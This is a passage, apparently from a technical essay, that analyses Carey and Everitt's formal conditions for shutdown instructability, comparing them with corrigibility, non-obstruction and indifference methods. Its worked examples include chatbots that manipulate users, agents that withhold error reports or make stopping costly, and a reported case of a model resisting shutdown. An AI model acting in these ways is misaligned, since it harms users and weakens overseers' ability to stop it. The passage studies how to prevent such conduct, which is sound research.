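where pa stands for the values of everything that directly affects the request. The model treats these as the information the human has when deciding whether to ask.

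Vigilance is a weaker requirement than rationality, because a vigilant human must request shutdown when stopping is better but may also request it when it isn't. A human can be vigilant with any amount of information, since one who knows nothing can request shutdown every time. Carey and Everitt point out that a human who knows more about what the agent will do can stay vigilant with fewer requests.

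The expectations depend on the true model and the agent's actual policy, including what the agent will do later, and not on the human's beliefs. An owner who reads a convincing but false report may be reasonable in letting the agent continue, but still fails to be vigilant, because continuing after such a report is worth −1 on average. Vigilance is therefore hard for the human to achieve alone, which is why the condition requires the agent's policy to *ensure* it.

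It also has an odd consequence for the chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask. By the formula, all of this chatbot's users are vigilant, even though they say "continue" exactly when the conversation is bad for them. The chatbot stops in those cases, so given its actual policy, letting it proceed is never worse than stopping it, and no user ever needs to ask it to stop. It therefore fails only on obedience, whereas the chatbot that manipulates users and then obeys them fails on vigilance in half of its conversations.

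Vigilance also doesn't require the agent to tell the human everything. Suppose a sound day at the shop is instead worth 3 and a bad day −1. An owner who hears nothing can expect ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1 from letting the agent continue, so the owner has no need to ask for a stop. A silent agent therefore runs every day and meets all three conditions. An owner who knew about the errors would have stopped it on the bad days and averaged 1.5.

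Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. The claim about withheld information looks too strong. It holds with the original numbers, where continuing is worth −1 to an owner who knows nothing, so a vigilant owner would stop a silent agent every day and the agent can run only if it tells the owner more. With the new numbers, the agent does better by staying silent. Carey writes in his thesis that the field still needs a theory of how to assure vigilance, and in particular of how to give an AI system an incentive to supply all the information its overseer needs.

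### What a stop would cost

Vigilance doesn't require the owner to shut down the agent that locked up the books, because it compares continuing with stopping, and stopping is even worse. Carey and Everitt also describe vigilance in words as asking for shutdown whenever the expected utility of letting the agent proceed is negative. Taken literally, that would have the owner accept a loss of 10 to avoid a loss of 5. The comparison in the formula is the better rule for the human, but it doesn't protect the human from an agent that makes stopping harmful, so a separate condition has to limit that harm.

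An agent can become indispensable without tricking anyone. Carey and Everitt mention a system that controls an electricity network, where just switching it off could be dangerous. A sudden stop does more harm as people come to rely on such a system more. To remain cautious, the system would have to keep an orderly handover possible, for instance by maintaining the manual controls and making sure somebody still knows how to use them.

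Caution is a weaker condition than it may sound, because it only constrains an average. Suppose that stopping the bookkeeping agent leaves the owner with 1 on nineteen days out of twenty, because of work the agent has already done, and with −10 on the twentieth, which is payday. The average is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so the agent is cautious. But on payday the owner is in the same position as before, and will accept a loss of 5 because stopping the agent is worse.

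Whether a policy is cautious also depends on which outcome is given zero utility. Suppose a medical agent's patient was seriously ill before the agent arrived. If zero means good health, there may be no cautious policy, because the patient would still be ill once the agent was stopped. If zero means how the patient would have fared without the agent, a policy is cautious as long as using the agent and then stopping it leaves the patient no worse off than that.

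Whether an agent counts as cautious also depends on when the shutdown is assumed to happen. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates the three conditions for a version of the off-switch game in which the human and the agent each see only part of the situation. In that version, caution means that the *prior* value of an immediate shutdown, averaged over the states in which the game might start, is at least zero. If this condition were applied to a longer interaction, the agent that locks up the books would satisfy it, because stopping it on the first morning would have done no harm. In the original condition, the shutdown comes after the agent's early decision D1 has taken effect, so U₀ includes the damage.

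### Safe and useless

A human who says "stop" every time, whatever the agent does, is vigilant. An obedient and cautious agent that works for this human is shutdown instructable, but it never gets anything done because it shuts down every time.

A system that always shuts down also qualifies, provided that stopping is harmless. It is obedient because it stops in every case, including do(H=0). The human is vigilant whatever they do, because the system stops whether or not they ask, so they never need to ask. In the shop, such a system is worth 0 to the owner and the honest agent is worth ½, though both meet the definition.

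The definition of shutdown instructability does not itself make an agent useful. According to Hudson, Soares and colleagues formally require the agent to otherwise optimise some utility function, and the definition has no such clause. Carey and Everitt instead put the optimisation in an algorithm. The agent maximises the expected value of a separate reward R, choosing only from policies that satisfy the three conditions.

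The choice of R still matters. If R counts the hours the agent runs, an agent in the second version of the shop would stay silent about its errors, because the constraints allow this and it keeps the agent running every day. If the owner asks for too many stops, the same agent has a reason to calm them down, as long as they still ask when they need to.

### How it compares with corrigibility

Carey and Everitt present shutdown instructability as a variant of corrigibility, and compare it with the four requirements of Soares and colleagues.

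Their first requirement is about attempts to alter the agent or turn it off. Obedience covers only turning it off, and is stricter than tolerance because the shutdown has to happen. An agent that stops on request but blocks every attempt to edit its goals while it is running could therefore be shutdown instructable.

Shutdown instructability keeps only part of the ban on manipulation and deception. Vigilance and caution together rule out some of the worst cases. If the agent threatens to do serious damage when someone stops it, and means it, it will usually fail on caution because stopping it is harmful. If it is bluffing and the human gives in when they should ask it to stop, it fails on vigilance. But the agent may still influence the human's mood, preferences or other instructions, as long as enough good comes with it.

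Shutdown instructability also requires broken safety measures to be repaired. If the wire from the button has broken, do(H=0) no longer leads to S = 0, and the agent is disobedient until somebody fixes the wire. Soares and colleagues would accept an agent that at least tells its programmers about the damage, but here a warning is enough only if it gets the wire repaired in time. Shutdown instructability also protects the human's ability to make the request. If H is the press of a button and someone has locked the door to the room, a human who needs to press it can't, so the agent fails to ensure vigilance. A causally indifferent agent has no reason to care whether the door is locked.

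The last requirement is that the agent preserves people's ability to correct it and creates only corrigible agents. S is defined to include subagents, so obedience requires them to stop when the human stops the main agent. It doesn't require them to be corrigible in any wider sense.

Some versions of the shutdown problem also forbid the agent to *cause* a request. In the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version, for example, agents must not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button. Shutdown instructability has no such rule, so an agent could frighten a human into asking for a stop every day and still qualify. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* also lacks the rule, and forbids only attempts to prevent requests in certain stated circumstances. Vigilance roughly specifies those circumstances as the ones in which the human would do better to stop the agent, given the information they have.

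### Behaviour and intention

Corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues describe it, depends partly on intentions, since the agent must not *attempt* to manipulate or deceive. Shutdown instructability depends on the agent's behavior and its consequences. An agent can therefore meet all three conditions even if it tries to deceive its owner, as long as the attempt fails and the owner still asks it to stop. It can also fail them by misleading its owner through an honest mistake.

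Carey and Everitt concede that definitions based on intent have some intuitive appeal, but such definitions would need a formal account of intent. A behavioural definition is easier to test because it doesn't require looking inside the agent. It also applies to systems that don't maximise any utility function, which is useful when a trained network's exact goals are unknown.

A case with a real model shows what each approach captures. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, had reported that models sometimes resist shutdown in one of its test environments. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in that environment and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task, not to preserve itself. The resistance disappeared when the team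 stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown came first.

By the behavioural definition, the model was disobedient under the original prompt, whatever its reasons. That seems right for anyone who needs the system to stop. But the reasons affect how to fix the problem, because a clearer prompt might do little if the model understood the instruction and disobeyed it in order to keep running. The definition also can't distinguish an agent that accepts being stopped from one that would resist if it found a way, unless the second agent finds one in the situations the causal model covers.

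### One agent and one human

Carey and Everitt describe shutdown instructability as a joint property of the human and the agent, because vigilance depends on both. An agent is shutdown instructable relative to a particular human and interaction.

Return to the honest bookkeeping agent, with the original numbers, and give it an owner who reads the daily report nine days out of ten. On the tenth day the owner lets it carry on regardless. Continuing without having read the report is worth −1 on average, so the owner ought to ask for a stop on those days and doesn't. The probability of vigilance is 0.9, and the agent no longer qualifies, although its behaviour hasn't changed. (It is still worth having, at 0.9 × ½ + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.35.)

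Either the agent or the owner could fix this. The agent could keep calling the owner until it is sure they have heard about the errors. Or the owner could make it a rule not to let the agent work on days when they haven't read the report. The owner is then vigilant every day, so the same agent qualifies as shutdown instructable again, and its value rises to 0.45. A developer advertising the agent as shutdown instructable would therefore have to say which customers this applies to and what those customers must do.

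## What does shutdown instructability guarantee?

If a policy is shutdown instructable, the human's expected utility is at least zero (Carey and Everitt, Proposition 6). The proof uses little more than the three conditions and some averaging. It uses each condition at a different step, and a weaker kind of obedience is enough for the result to hold.

### The proof

As before, pa is the information the human has when deciding whether to ask for a stop, and U₀ is the utility they would get if the system shut down. A piece of information is *bad* if, given that information, the human's expected utility is lower than it would be under shutdown, so that E[U | pa] < E[U₀ | pa]. Otherwise it is *fine*. We can ignore information with probability zero, since it doesn't affect the average.

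The system always shuts down after bad information, for two reasons:

- The human is vigilant with probability one, so they are vigilant whatever information they receive. If it is bad, they ask for a stop, and H = 0.
- An obedient system shuts down when someone sets H to 0 from outside. After bad information H is 0 already, so setting it to 0 would change nothing. The system therefore also shuts down when the request has its ordinary causes.

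The rest is a calculation, which Carey writes out in full in his thesis:

1. E[U] = Σ_bad P(pa) E[U | pa] + Σ_fine P(pa) E[U | pa]. Expected utility is an average over everything the human might know, split here into two sums.
2. This is at least Σ_bad P(pa) E[U | pa] + Σ_fine P(pa) E[U₀ | pa]. After fine information, the human expects at least as much as from a shutdown, by definition.
3. That equals Σ_bad P(pa) E[U₀ | pa] + Σ_fine P(pa) E[U₀ | pa]. After bad information the system shuts down, so U and U₀ are the same.
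4. That equals E[U₀]. The human has the information before the shutdown, so setting S to 0 doesn't change how likely each piece of information is.
5. E[U₀] is at least zero, by caution.

The calculation allows for bad information, but the human never has any under a policy that meets the conditions, because if the system shuts down, they get exactly what a shutdown would have given them. For example, on a day with errors, the honest bookkeeping agent's owner reads the report, asks for a stop and gets 0, which is also the value of U₀. The guarantee is therefore stronger than it first looks: whatever the human has learned, they do at least as well on average as they would if the system had shut down.

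The proof uses caution only in its last line. Without caution, it still gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀], but this can be a weak guarantee. The owner whose agent locks up the books, for example, still loses 5 instead of 10.

The proof also doesn't need full obedience. The system only has to shut down when the human actually asks, which is obedience on distribution, so weak shutdown instructability is enough for the result. The stronger condition with do(H=0) adds nothing to the expected benefit as long as people's preferences and requests match the model, but it is useful when people change.

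### Stopping without a request

Halfway through the proof, we know that the system shuts down after bad information. The calculation that follows doesn't depend on why it does so. Carey and Everitt turn this halfway point into a definition of its own. A policy is *shutdown aligned* if, for every pa that can occur,

E[U | pa] < E[U₀ | pa] implies P(S=0 | pa) = 1.

This definition doesn't include the request H. A shutdown aligned system stops whenever the human would need it to, whether or not anyone asks, and it may also stop at other times. It follows immediately from the proof above that every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned (Proposition 9), and that every policy that is both cautious and shutdown aligned is beneficial (Proposition 8).

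By the same reasoning as before, a policy is shutdown aligned exactly when it never leaves the human with bad information.

Carey and Everitt introduce the idea because shutdown instructability seems to require constant supervision, which may be impractical. Suppose the shop owner goes away for a week, and the bookkeeping agent stops by itself on days when it is making errors. The owner gets the usual ½ a day without reading any reports. If the agent would also have stopped on request, it is shutdown instructable as well, since an owner who never needs to ask counts as vigilant even without monitoring the agent. So shutdown instructability requires supervision only when the agent can't be relied on to stop by itself.

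But an agent can also be shutdown aligned without taking any notice of requests. The clearest case is the chatbot that manipulates users and then does the opposite of what they ask. Its manipulation reverses every request, so it can work out what each user values:

| User | The manipulated user's request | What the chatbot does | U | U₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits from the chat (L = 1) | Stop | Carries on | 1 | 0 |
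| Would be better off without it (L = 0) | Continue | Stops | 0 | 0 |

The user does no worse in either row than they would after a shutdown, so the policy is shutdown aligned. Stopping is harmless, so the policy is also cautious, even though it disobeys every request it receives.

Disobedience can even make the human better off. Suppose the shop owner gets no reports and, being vigilant, says "stop" every day. An obedient agent gives this owner an expected utility of 0. An agent that knows when its work is sound, and ignores the request only on those days, gives ½. This agent is shutdown aligned, because an owner with no information does better on average with it than without it. Anyone who cares only about expected utility in the model as specified should prefer the disobedient agent.

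### When alignment requires obedience

Both of these disobedient agents know something that makes the request unnecessary. An agent that doesn't know when to stop has more reason to listen, and Carey and Everitt's Theorem 10 tries to make this precise. According to the theorem, a shutdown aligned policy is weakly shutdown instructable if it meets four conditions:

- *No indiscriminate shutdown*. The system doesn't shut down in every case.
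- *Control over shutdown*. The system's later decision D2 always settles whether it shuts down. This rules out subagents that carry on without it, and people who pull the plug.
- *Uncertainty about values*. If the human asks for a stop, or fails to be vigilant, then for all the system can tell, stopping may be the better option.
- *Caution*. Shutting down leaves the human with an expected utility of at least zero.

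The chatbot's users know whether the conversation is good for them. Suppose the chatbot can't tell, and it carries on when a user asks it to stop. One of the users who look the same to it may know the conversation is bad for them. The chatbot acts on what it sees, so it carries on with that user too, who would have been better off if it had stopped. It therefore isn't shutdown aligned. A chatbot in this position can only be shutdown aligned if it stops when users ask.

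This argument doesn't apply to the chatbot that inverts requests, because when it receives "stop", it is certain that the user is enjoying the conversation.

Vigilance needs no separate argument, since a shutdown aligned policy never leaves the human with bad information, and so the human never fails to request shutdown when they should. The result is only *weak* instructability because the argument covers only requests that actually occur.

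The condition against indiscriminate shutdown seems unnecessary, because a cautious system that always shuts down is shutdown instructable anyway. The proof uses the condition only to find some observation after which the system does not shut down.

A more serious problem is that the formal uncertainty condition is much stricter than its description in words. As Carey and Everitt print it and use it in the proof, it requires that if there is any chance of a request or of a lapse in vigilance, the human might have bad information *whatever* the system observes. The honest chatbot fails this condition because, when an unmanipulated user says "continue", it can be sure that continuing is good for them. No shutdown aligned policy can meet the condition unless the human never asks for a stop, because under such a policy there is no bad information. Taken literally, the theorem is true but covers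 almost nothing of interest. The informal argument is still persuasive where the human knows what is good for them and the agent doesn't, but a useful general theorem would need a different uncertainty condition.

### Changing one's mind

Carey and Everitt suggest distinguishing the honest chatbot from the one that inverts requests by asking what would happen if the human changed their mind. They take the idea from Alexander Turner, who called the property *non-obstruction* in 2020 and proposed it as an underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems. Michael Dennis replied that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction.

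Formally, a policy *weakly outperforms shutdown* if E[U] ≥ E[U₀], meaning the human's expected utility is at least as high with the system running under that policy as with it shut down. A change of mind is a pair of interventions that replace the human's utility function and the function for how they respond, while leaving the agent's policy the same. For example, someone who comes to dislike the chatbot gets less from talking to it and also starts asking it to stop. A policy is *non-obstructive* with respect to a list of such changes if it weakly outperforms shutdown after each of them.

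(The conference paper prints a strict inequality, E[U] > E[U₀], where the thesis has ≥. The thesis must be right. A system that always shuts down gives E[U] = E[U₀], and the strict version would count it as obstructive although it obeys every request.)

No agent can be expected to cope with every change, because some make the human stop paying attention. Carey and Everitt therefore restrict the list to changes that *preserve vigilance*, meaning that the human is still vigilant after the change in every case where they were vigilant before it.

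This restriction leaves out some ordinary changes of mind. One example involves the silent agent in the second version of the shop, where a sound day is worth 3 and a bad day −1. If the owner takes on a client who is strict about accounts, a bad day might be worth −5 instead. Letting the agent run is then worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 5 = −1. The agent would stop if the owner asked. But if the owner carries on as before and doesn't ask, they are no longer vigilant, so the restriction excludes this change. A shutdown instructable agent can therefore leave someone worse off after a modest shift in their values, because it never got them into the habit of checking.

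### Obedience and vigilance are equivalent to non-obstruction

With that restriction, Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all vigilance-preserving changes (Theorem 14).

One direction reuses the benefit proof. If a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance, both properties still hold after any change on the list. The human is still vigilant because the change preserves vigilance. The system is still obedient because the new utility function comes after the shutdown in the causal order, so it can't affect whether the system shuts down. Changing how the human responds doesn't affect obedience either, because do(H=0) replaces the human's way of responding. The first four lines of the calculation then give E[U] ≥ E[U₀] in the changed model.

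Obedience on distribution depends on when the human asks for shutdown, so it can fail if the human starts responding differently. The stronger form, obedience under do(H=0), is useful here because it holds regardless of such changes.

For the other direction, we take a policy that fails one of the conditions and construct a change that makes the policy do worse than shutdown. There are two cases.

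*Vigilance sometimes lapses.* We keep the human's responses fixed and change only their utility, so that they suffer a large loss whenever they have bad information and the system keeps running. Their utility is otherwise unchanged. Their vigilance doesn't change, because stopping is still better wherever it was better before, and everything else is the same. But the system keeps running after some of the lapses, so a large enough loss makes E[U] less than E[U₀].

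For example, the honest agent is worth 0.35 a day to the shop owner who reads the report nine days out of ten, which is better than shutdown. But if letting the agent run on an unread day loses the owner 10, instead of 1 on average, the agent is worth 0.9 × ½ − 0.1 × 10 = −0.55 a day, and the owner would do better without it.

*The human is always vigilant, but the system would ignore some requests.* In this case, there is some information after which the system might ignore a request. We can change the human's responses so that they ask for a stop when they have this information, and change their utility so that they suffer a large loss if they ask and the system carries on. This human is still vigilant, since they only ask for more stops than before. Again, a large enough loss makes the policy worse than shutdown.

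Suppose the chatbot that ignores "stop" from happy users now has happy users who ask to stop because they have a train to catch, and who lose 10 if it keeps them talking. The chatbot stops for the unhappy half of its users, who get 0, but continues with the happy half, so expected utility falls from ½ to −5. Always shutting down would still give 0.

Carey and Everitt regard the theorem as a partial confirmation of Dennis's conjecture. It is partial because shutdown instructability also requires caution, which non-obstruction doesn't. The agent that locks up the books is non-obstructive under every change on the list. It keeps its owner in a position where stopping is no better than continuing, and it would obey at once if that changed. The definition uses shutting the system down *after* its early decision as the comparison, so both outcomes include the damage already done. The owner is still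 worse off than if the agent had never been installed.

### Why shutdown alignment isn't enough

The chatbot that inverts requests fails this test. Carey and Everitt imagine a change after which users just want the chatbot to obey them, while their responses stay as they were. (The formula they print for the new utility is hard to interpret, but their figures come out right if U is 1 when the chatbot does what the user asked and −1 when it does the opposite.)

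The manipulative chatbot always does the opposite of what its users ask, so they get −1. If it had shut down, half of them would have got what they asked for and half wouldn't, for an average of 0. The policy therefore does worse than shutdown, even though the change preserves vigilance, because the only users who would be better off with a stop are those who say "stop". The honest chatbot, which does what people ask, now gives its users 1. So shutdown alignment doesn't imply non-obstruction under vigilance-preserving changes (Proposition 15).

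The two chatbots get their information about the user's interests from different sources. The manipulative one relies on a fixed rule that users who say "stop" are enjoying themselves, and this rule fails as soon as users start to care about something else. The honest one relies on what users request. If their interests change, they either make different requests or make the same requests for new reasons, and the chatbot does the right thing in both cases without having to detect the change.

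Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned. So if a class of changes is mild enough that *every* shutdown aligned policy is non-obstructive under it, then every shutdown instructable policy is too, and shutdown alignment can't do better on this measure. With this argument, Carey and Everitt give a good answer to the possible objection that preserving vigilance is an arbitrary restriction and that shutdown aligned systems might do well under a different one.

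The practical significance of the "only if" half of Theorem 14 is less clear. The theorem covers *all* vigilance-preserving changes, and the proof uses sufficiently large losses in exactly the situations where the policy fails. Real people's values change in more limited ways. For example, the chatbot that ignores happy users causes no problem for someone who merely comes to dislike chatbots, since it stops for unhappy users who ask. Over a realistic list of changes, some disobedient agents would be non-obstructive, but whether that is reassuring depends on how confident one is in the list. The train example suggests some caution because it involves nothing unusual.

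### How much the guarantee is worth

The benefit result concerns average utility. Suppose the bookkeeping agent gives the owner a utility of 1 on most days, but on one day in a thousand it makes an unpredictable mistake with a utility of −400. The average is 0.999 − 0.4, or about 0.6, so a vigilant owner has no reason to stop the agent, and the policy can meet all three conditions. Carey and Everitt assume that U already includes any aversion to risk. This formally answers the objection that the result allows rare but ruinous losses, since an owner who fears ruin can assign it a utility far below −400, but it makes the guarantee depend more on specifying U correctly.

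The average is also of one person's utility, so other people count only as far as that person cares about them. Carey and Everitt accept that users may make unreasonable or harmful requests, and that designers would need separate constraints for these.

The human's knowledge further limits the guarantee. The human does at least as well as with a shutdown *given their information*, which the agent's early decision D1 can affect. The proof doesn't require the agent to tell the human anything that would help them do better than this, so the guarantee also covers the silent agent in the shop.

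Then there is the requirement that obedience and vigilance hold with probability one, which no real system or person will meet. Carey and Everitt defend it on the grounds that any lapse leaves some possible world in which the human suffers from having lost control. For fixed stakes, though, it is easy to extend the benefit proof to cover near misses. Let q be the probability that the human has bad information and the system keeps running anyway, either because they don't ask or because it doesn't obey. Let K be the most they can lose when it runs instead of stopping. Everywhere else the calculation goes through as before, so

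E[U] ≥ E[U₀] − qK.

For the owner who skips one report in ten, q is 0.1 and K is 3, so the agent can be at most 0.3 a day worse than shutdown, and it is in fact 0.35 better. If lapses happen one time in a thousand and the worst loss is 5, the expected loss from lapses is at most 0.005. With a worst loss of a million, it could reach 1,000. The proof of Theorem 14 in effect lets K grow without limit, so the guarantee holds only if q is exactly zero. In practice a designer can reduce either number. Limiting the damage an agent can do reduces K, which makes an imperfectly attentive human much less dangerous.

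Finally, the proof assumes a policy that meets the three conditions, but doesn't show that one exists or how to recognise it. Obedience requires a definition of shutdown that covers every subagent. Vigilance and caution both refer to U, the human's true utility, which designers find hard to write down. The step from the conditions to a non-negative expected utility takes five lines of arithmetic, so most of the difficulty must lie in the conditions themselves.

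## Does an agent with no reason to influence the request avoid manipulating people?

An indifferent agent gains nothing by changing the request, but it can still damage someone's judgement while pursuing another goal. Carey and Everitt describe a case in which the agent manipulates the human under both indifference methods, leaving the human worse off than if it had shut down.

### Incentive, intention and vigilance

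Causal models offer at least three ways to make "the agent doesn't manipulate the human" precise, where H is the request that the agent might tamper with:

- *No incentive.* The agent has no instrumental control incentive on H, so its influence on the request makes no difference to its utility.
- *No intention.* The agent didn't choose its policy in order to bring about particular requests.
- *Vigilance.* Whatever the agent is after, the human still asks for a stop whenever stopping would be better, given what they know.

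*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduced the incentive version under the name "control incentive". Under an older test, an agent had an incentive to control a variable if it would gain from setting that variable by magic. By that test, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even though no move can do this. The newer definition counts only influence that the agent's own decision can have.

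In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward and colleagues start their definition of intention from the idea that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

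Formally, let R be the agent's own utility. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes an outcome of a variable O if there is an alternative policy π̂, and a set of variables Y that includes O, such that

E[R under π] ≤ E[R under π̂, with Y fixed at the values it would have under π],

and no smaller set would do. The set allows for several reasons at once. Someone may give to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, when no single one of these would have been enough. The minimality condition leaves out the charity's newsletter, which the donor also receives. The definition can also fix the variables in some circumstances and not in others. A recommender that shows addictive videos intends people to watch them, but it doesn't intend the views it gets when a user happens to fall asleep with the app running.

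*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposed an earlier definition of intention. As Ward and colleagues restate it, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to influence the variable, the outcome is possible under its policy, and the outcome is the best one possible. Suppose the recommender earns most from sleeping users but can't put anyone to sleep. By this definition, it intends to get views only from sleeping users, and doesn't intend any of the views it actually got with addictive videos.

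An experimenter can also test for intent by guaranteeing an outcome by other means and checking whether the agent changes what it does. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" once. When the user asked about breakfast, the model hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user's question already mentioned a banana, but not if it mentioned an apple, so by this test it intended "banana" and not "apple".

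The test can mislead when applied naively. GPT-4 translated a French text on how to make the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The test would therefore imply that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user. Ward and colleagues prove that the test gives the same result as their definition if the agent acts optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only when the new one is strictly better. These are demanding conditions for a language model.

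### Where the three come apart

Suppose a chatbot earns 1 if the conversation continues and 0 if it stops, and half of its users would ask it to stop. If it behaves honestly, it earns ½ on average. It could earn 1 by talking everyone out of asking or by disabling the stop button.

An instrumental control incentive exists only if it holds under *every* optimal policy. One optimal policy is to disable the button, after which influencing the request doesn't matter to the chatbot, so there is no such incentive. But a chatbot that chooses persuasion still intends to influence the request, because honesty would also have earned 1 if everyone had been certain to say "continue".

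An agent can also have an incentive to influence people without intending to. Intention depends on the agent's own model of the world, so a chatbot can't intend to keep people talking with its charm if its model leaves out that effect.

Vigilance is separate from both. Suppose the bookkeeping agent exaggerates its errors to make sure the shop owner stops it on bad days. It intends to influence the request, and it does so by misleading the owner. But it has still ensured vigilance, because the owner asks for a stop whenever one is needed.

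### Manipulation as a by-product

The case that defeats both indifference methods (Example 25 in Carey and Everitt) has nothing to do with avoiding shutdown. To give it a story, suppose that a chatbot earns a small commission by flattering its users into buying things, and that flattery makes some of them stay when they ought to leave. The variables are:

- L is 1 if the user is better off continuing and 0 if they are better off stopping, with probability ½ each.
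- E is 1 if flattery would cloud this user's judgement and 0 if it wouldn't, again with probability ½ each.
- D1 is 1 if the chatbot manipulates the user.
- H = L ∨ (D1 ∧ E) is the request. The user says "continue" if they are better off continuing, or if the chatbot manipulates them and they are susceptible.
- S = H, because the chatbot obeys.
- U = S(4L − 3) is the user's utility, which is 1 if a good conversation continues, −3 if a bad one does, and 0 after a stop.

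The chatbot's reward depends on the request. After "continue" it gets R1 = γD1 + S, where γ is the commission. After "stop" it gets R0 = −S, so it loses 1 if it keeps running. A positive constant β weights this second reward.

(These functions for H and U correct what seem to be misprints. Carey and Everitt print H = L ∧ (D1 ∨ E), under which manipulation would make people's requests more accurate, and U = S(3L − 4), under which nobody benefits from continuing. The versions here match their verbal description and produce their result of −¼.)

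| User | Share | Without manipulation | With manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better off continuing | ½ | Continues, U = 1 | Continues, U = 1 |
| Better off stopping, not susceptible | ¼ | Stops, U = 0 | Stops, U = 0 |
| Better off stopping, susceptible | ¼ | Stops, U = 0 | Continues, U = −3 |
| Average | | ½ | −¼ |

Given H = 1, a utility-indifferent agent expects a normal reward of 1 without manipulation and 1 + γ with it, so it manipulates. A causally indifferent agent compares the same two numbers under do(H=1). Under do(H=0) it stops and gets 0 whether or not it manipulates, so it manipulates too. Any positive commission γ is enough to produce this result. A harsher penalty β for failing to stop doesn't change it, because the agent always stops when asked.

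The manipulative policy is obedient, and it is cautious because stopping always leaves the user with 0. It fails only the vigilance condition, in a quarter of conversations. Shutting down at once would give the user 0. An honest policy that meets all three conditions of shutdown instructability would give ½, but neither method selects it.

This agent has done nothing wrong by the other two standards. The causally indifferent version's score doesn't depend on the real request, so it has neither an incentive nor an intention to change it. It would also pass the behavioural test, because it would still flatter people who were certain to say "continue" anyway. It might fail a stricter standard of intention. Lawyers distinguish *direct* intent, which covers outcomes someone wants, from *indirect* intent, which also covers the almost certain side effects of those outcomes. A chatbot with thousands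 of users can be almost certain that some will stay too long. But Ward and colleagues deliberately limit their definition to direct intent.

### Influence without an incentive

The *impact incentive* is a separate concept that is meant to cover side effects of this kind. Roughly, an agent has an impact incentive on a variable if acting optimally requires affecting that variable, whether or not the agent benefits from the effect. The flattering chatbot has an impact incentive on the request because every optimal policy includes the flattery, which changes what some users say. Removing an instrumental control incentive does not remove the impact incentive.

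Armstrong and Gorman argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* that the problem goes beyond side effects. They criticise Carey and colleagues' recommender-system method, an early relative of the path-specific objectives. The system picks posts by predicting what users would click if the posts hadn't changed their opinions, so it gains nothing by changing those opinions.

Their counterexample is a mobile game with a matchmaker that chooses opponents for new players. A player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon tends to overrate that weapon and buy it. The designer therefore has the matchmaker predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had stayed the same. This works when the choice is between a longsword and a flashier sword that costs more and is no better. With the old ranking, the player would buy the cheaper sword whichever opponent they met, so the matchmaker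 gains nothing by choosing an opponent who has the expensive one.

The method can fail if the expensive weapon is a mace. Watching a mace in use changes the player's ranking, but also teaches them how to fight with one. These changes always occur together in the data, so the matchmaker must predict, without any examples, what a player who had learned about maces but kept the old ranking would buy. If its model attributes mace purchases to the ranking, the method works as intended. If the model attributes them to the skill, it fits the data equally well, but holding the ranking fixed makes no difference and the matchmaker keeps promoting the mace. Rare exceptions in the data may not help much. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who hasn't noticed which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks, and a matchmaker that then treats every player like this artist.

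Everitt agreed in the discussion that influence can remain as a side effect, and said this was why he and his co-authors had changed the term to "*instrumental* control incentive". The reply was that the agent could learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose, which is worse than an ordinary side effect.

The method still has some value. In Holtman's example from the same discussion, a recommender lines up five posts, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They click each cat post with probability 50%. They click the first panda post with probability only 40%, but after reading it they click every later one. Five cat posts bring about 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts bring 2, so a system that maximises clicks shows pandas. A system that assumes people's opinions stay fixed predicts only 0.66 clicks from the pandas, so it shows cats. But Holtman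 adds that if every available post changes people's opinions, the system will change them whichever posts it shows. In the matchmaker example, one could also hold the player's skill fixed, and then whatever else the opponent affects, but each step makes the matchmaker worse at matching players. He suggests that picking opponents at random would be simpler.

A similar confusion could affect the request to stop. Suppose nearly all the users who say "continue" in a chatbot's training data are people it has charmed. The chatbot's model might attribute long conversations to the charm instead of the request, and the chatbot would then charm people even when it plans under do(H=1). Sending "continue" and "stop" signals at random during training should help separate the effect of the request from that of the charm. Armstrong and Gorman similarly suggest defining the counterfactual by a random future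 event that the agent's present decisions can't affect (an unriggable event, in the earlier terminology). Randomization wouldn't help with the flattering chatbot, which manipulates people even though its model is perfectly accurate.

### What the theorems assume

Carey and Everitt nevertheless prove that both indifference methods can lead to shutdown instructability. Both proofs use a shutdown reward R_S that is −k if the system fails to shut down and 0 if it succeeds.

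For utility indifference (Proposition 16), there are four conditions:

1. Every policy whose first decision maximises E[R_N | H=1] ensures vigilance.
2. After any such first decision, the agent can still obey every request that actually occurs.
3. Under every policy, the human might ask for a stop and might not.
4. Under every policy, shutting down leaves the human with an expected utility of at least zero.

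Then for some k, the method returns a weakly shutdown instructable policy.

For causal indifference (Proposition 17), there are only two:

1. Once k is large enough, every policy that maximises the causal indifference score ensures vigilance and is cautious.
2. At least one policy is obedient.

Then for some k, the method returns a fully shutdown instructable policy.

The second condition is much weaker than its counterpart for utility indifference. It requires only that at least one obedient policy exists, because the penalty makes the agent look for one.

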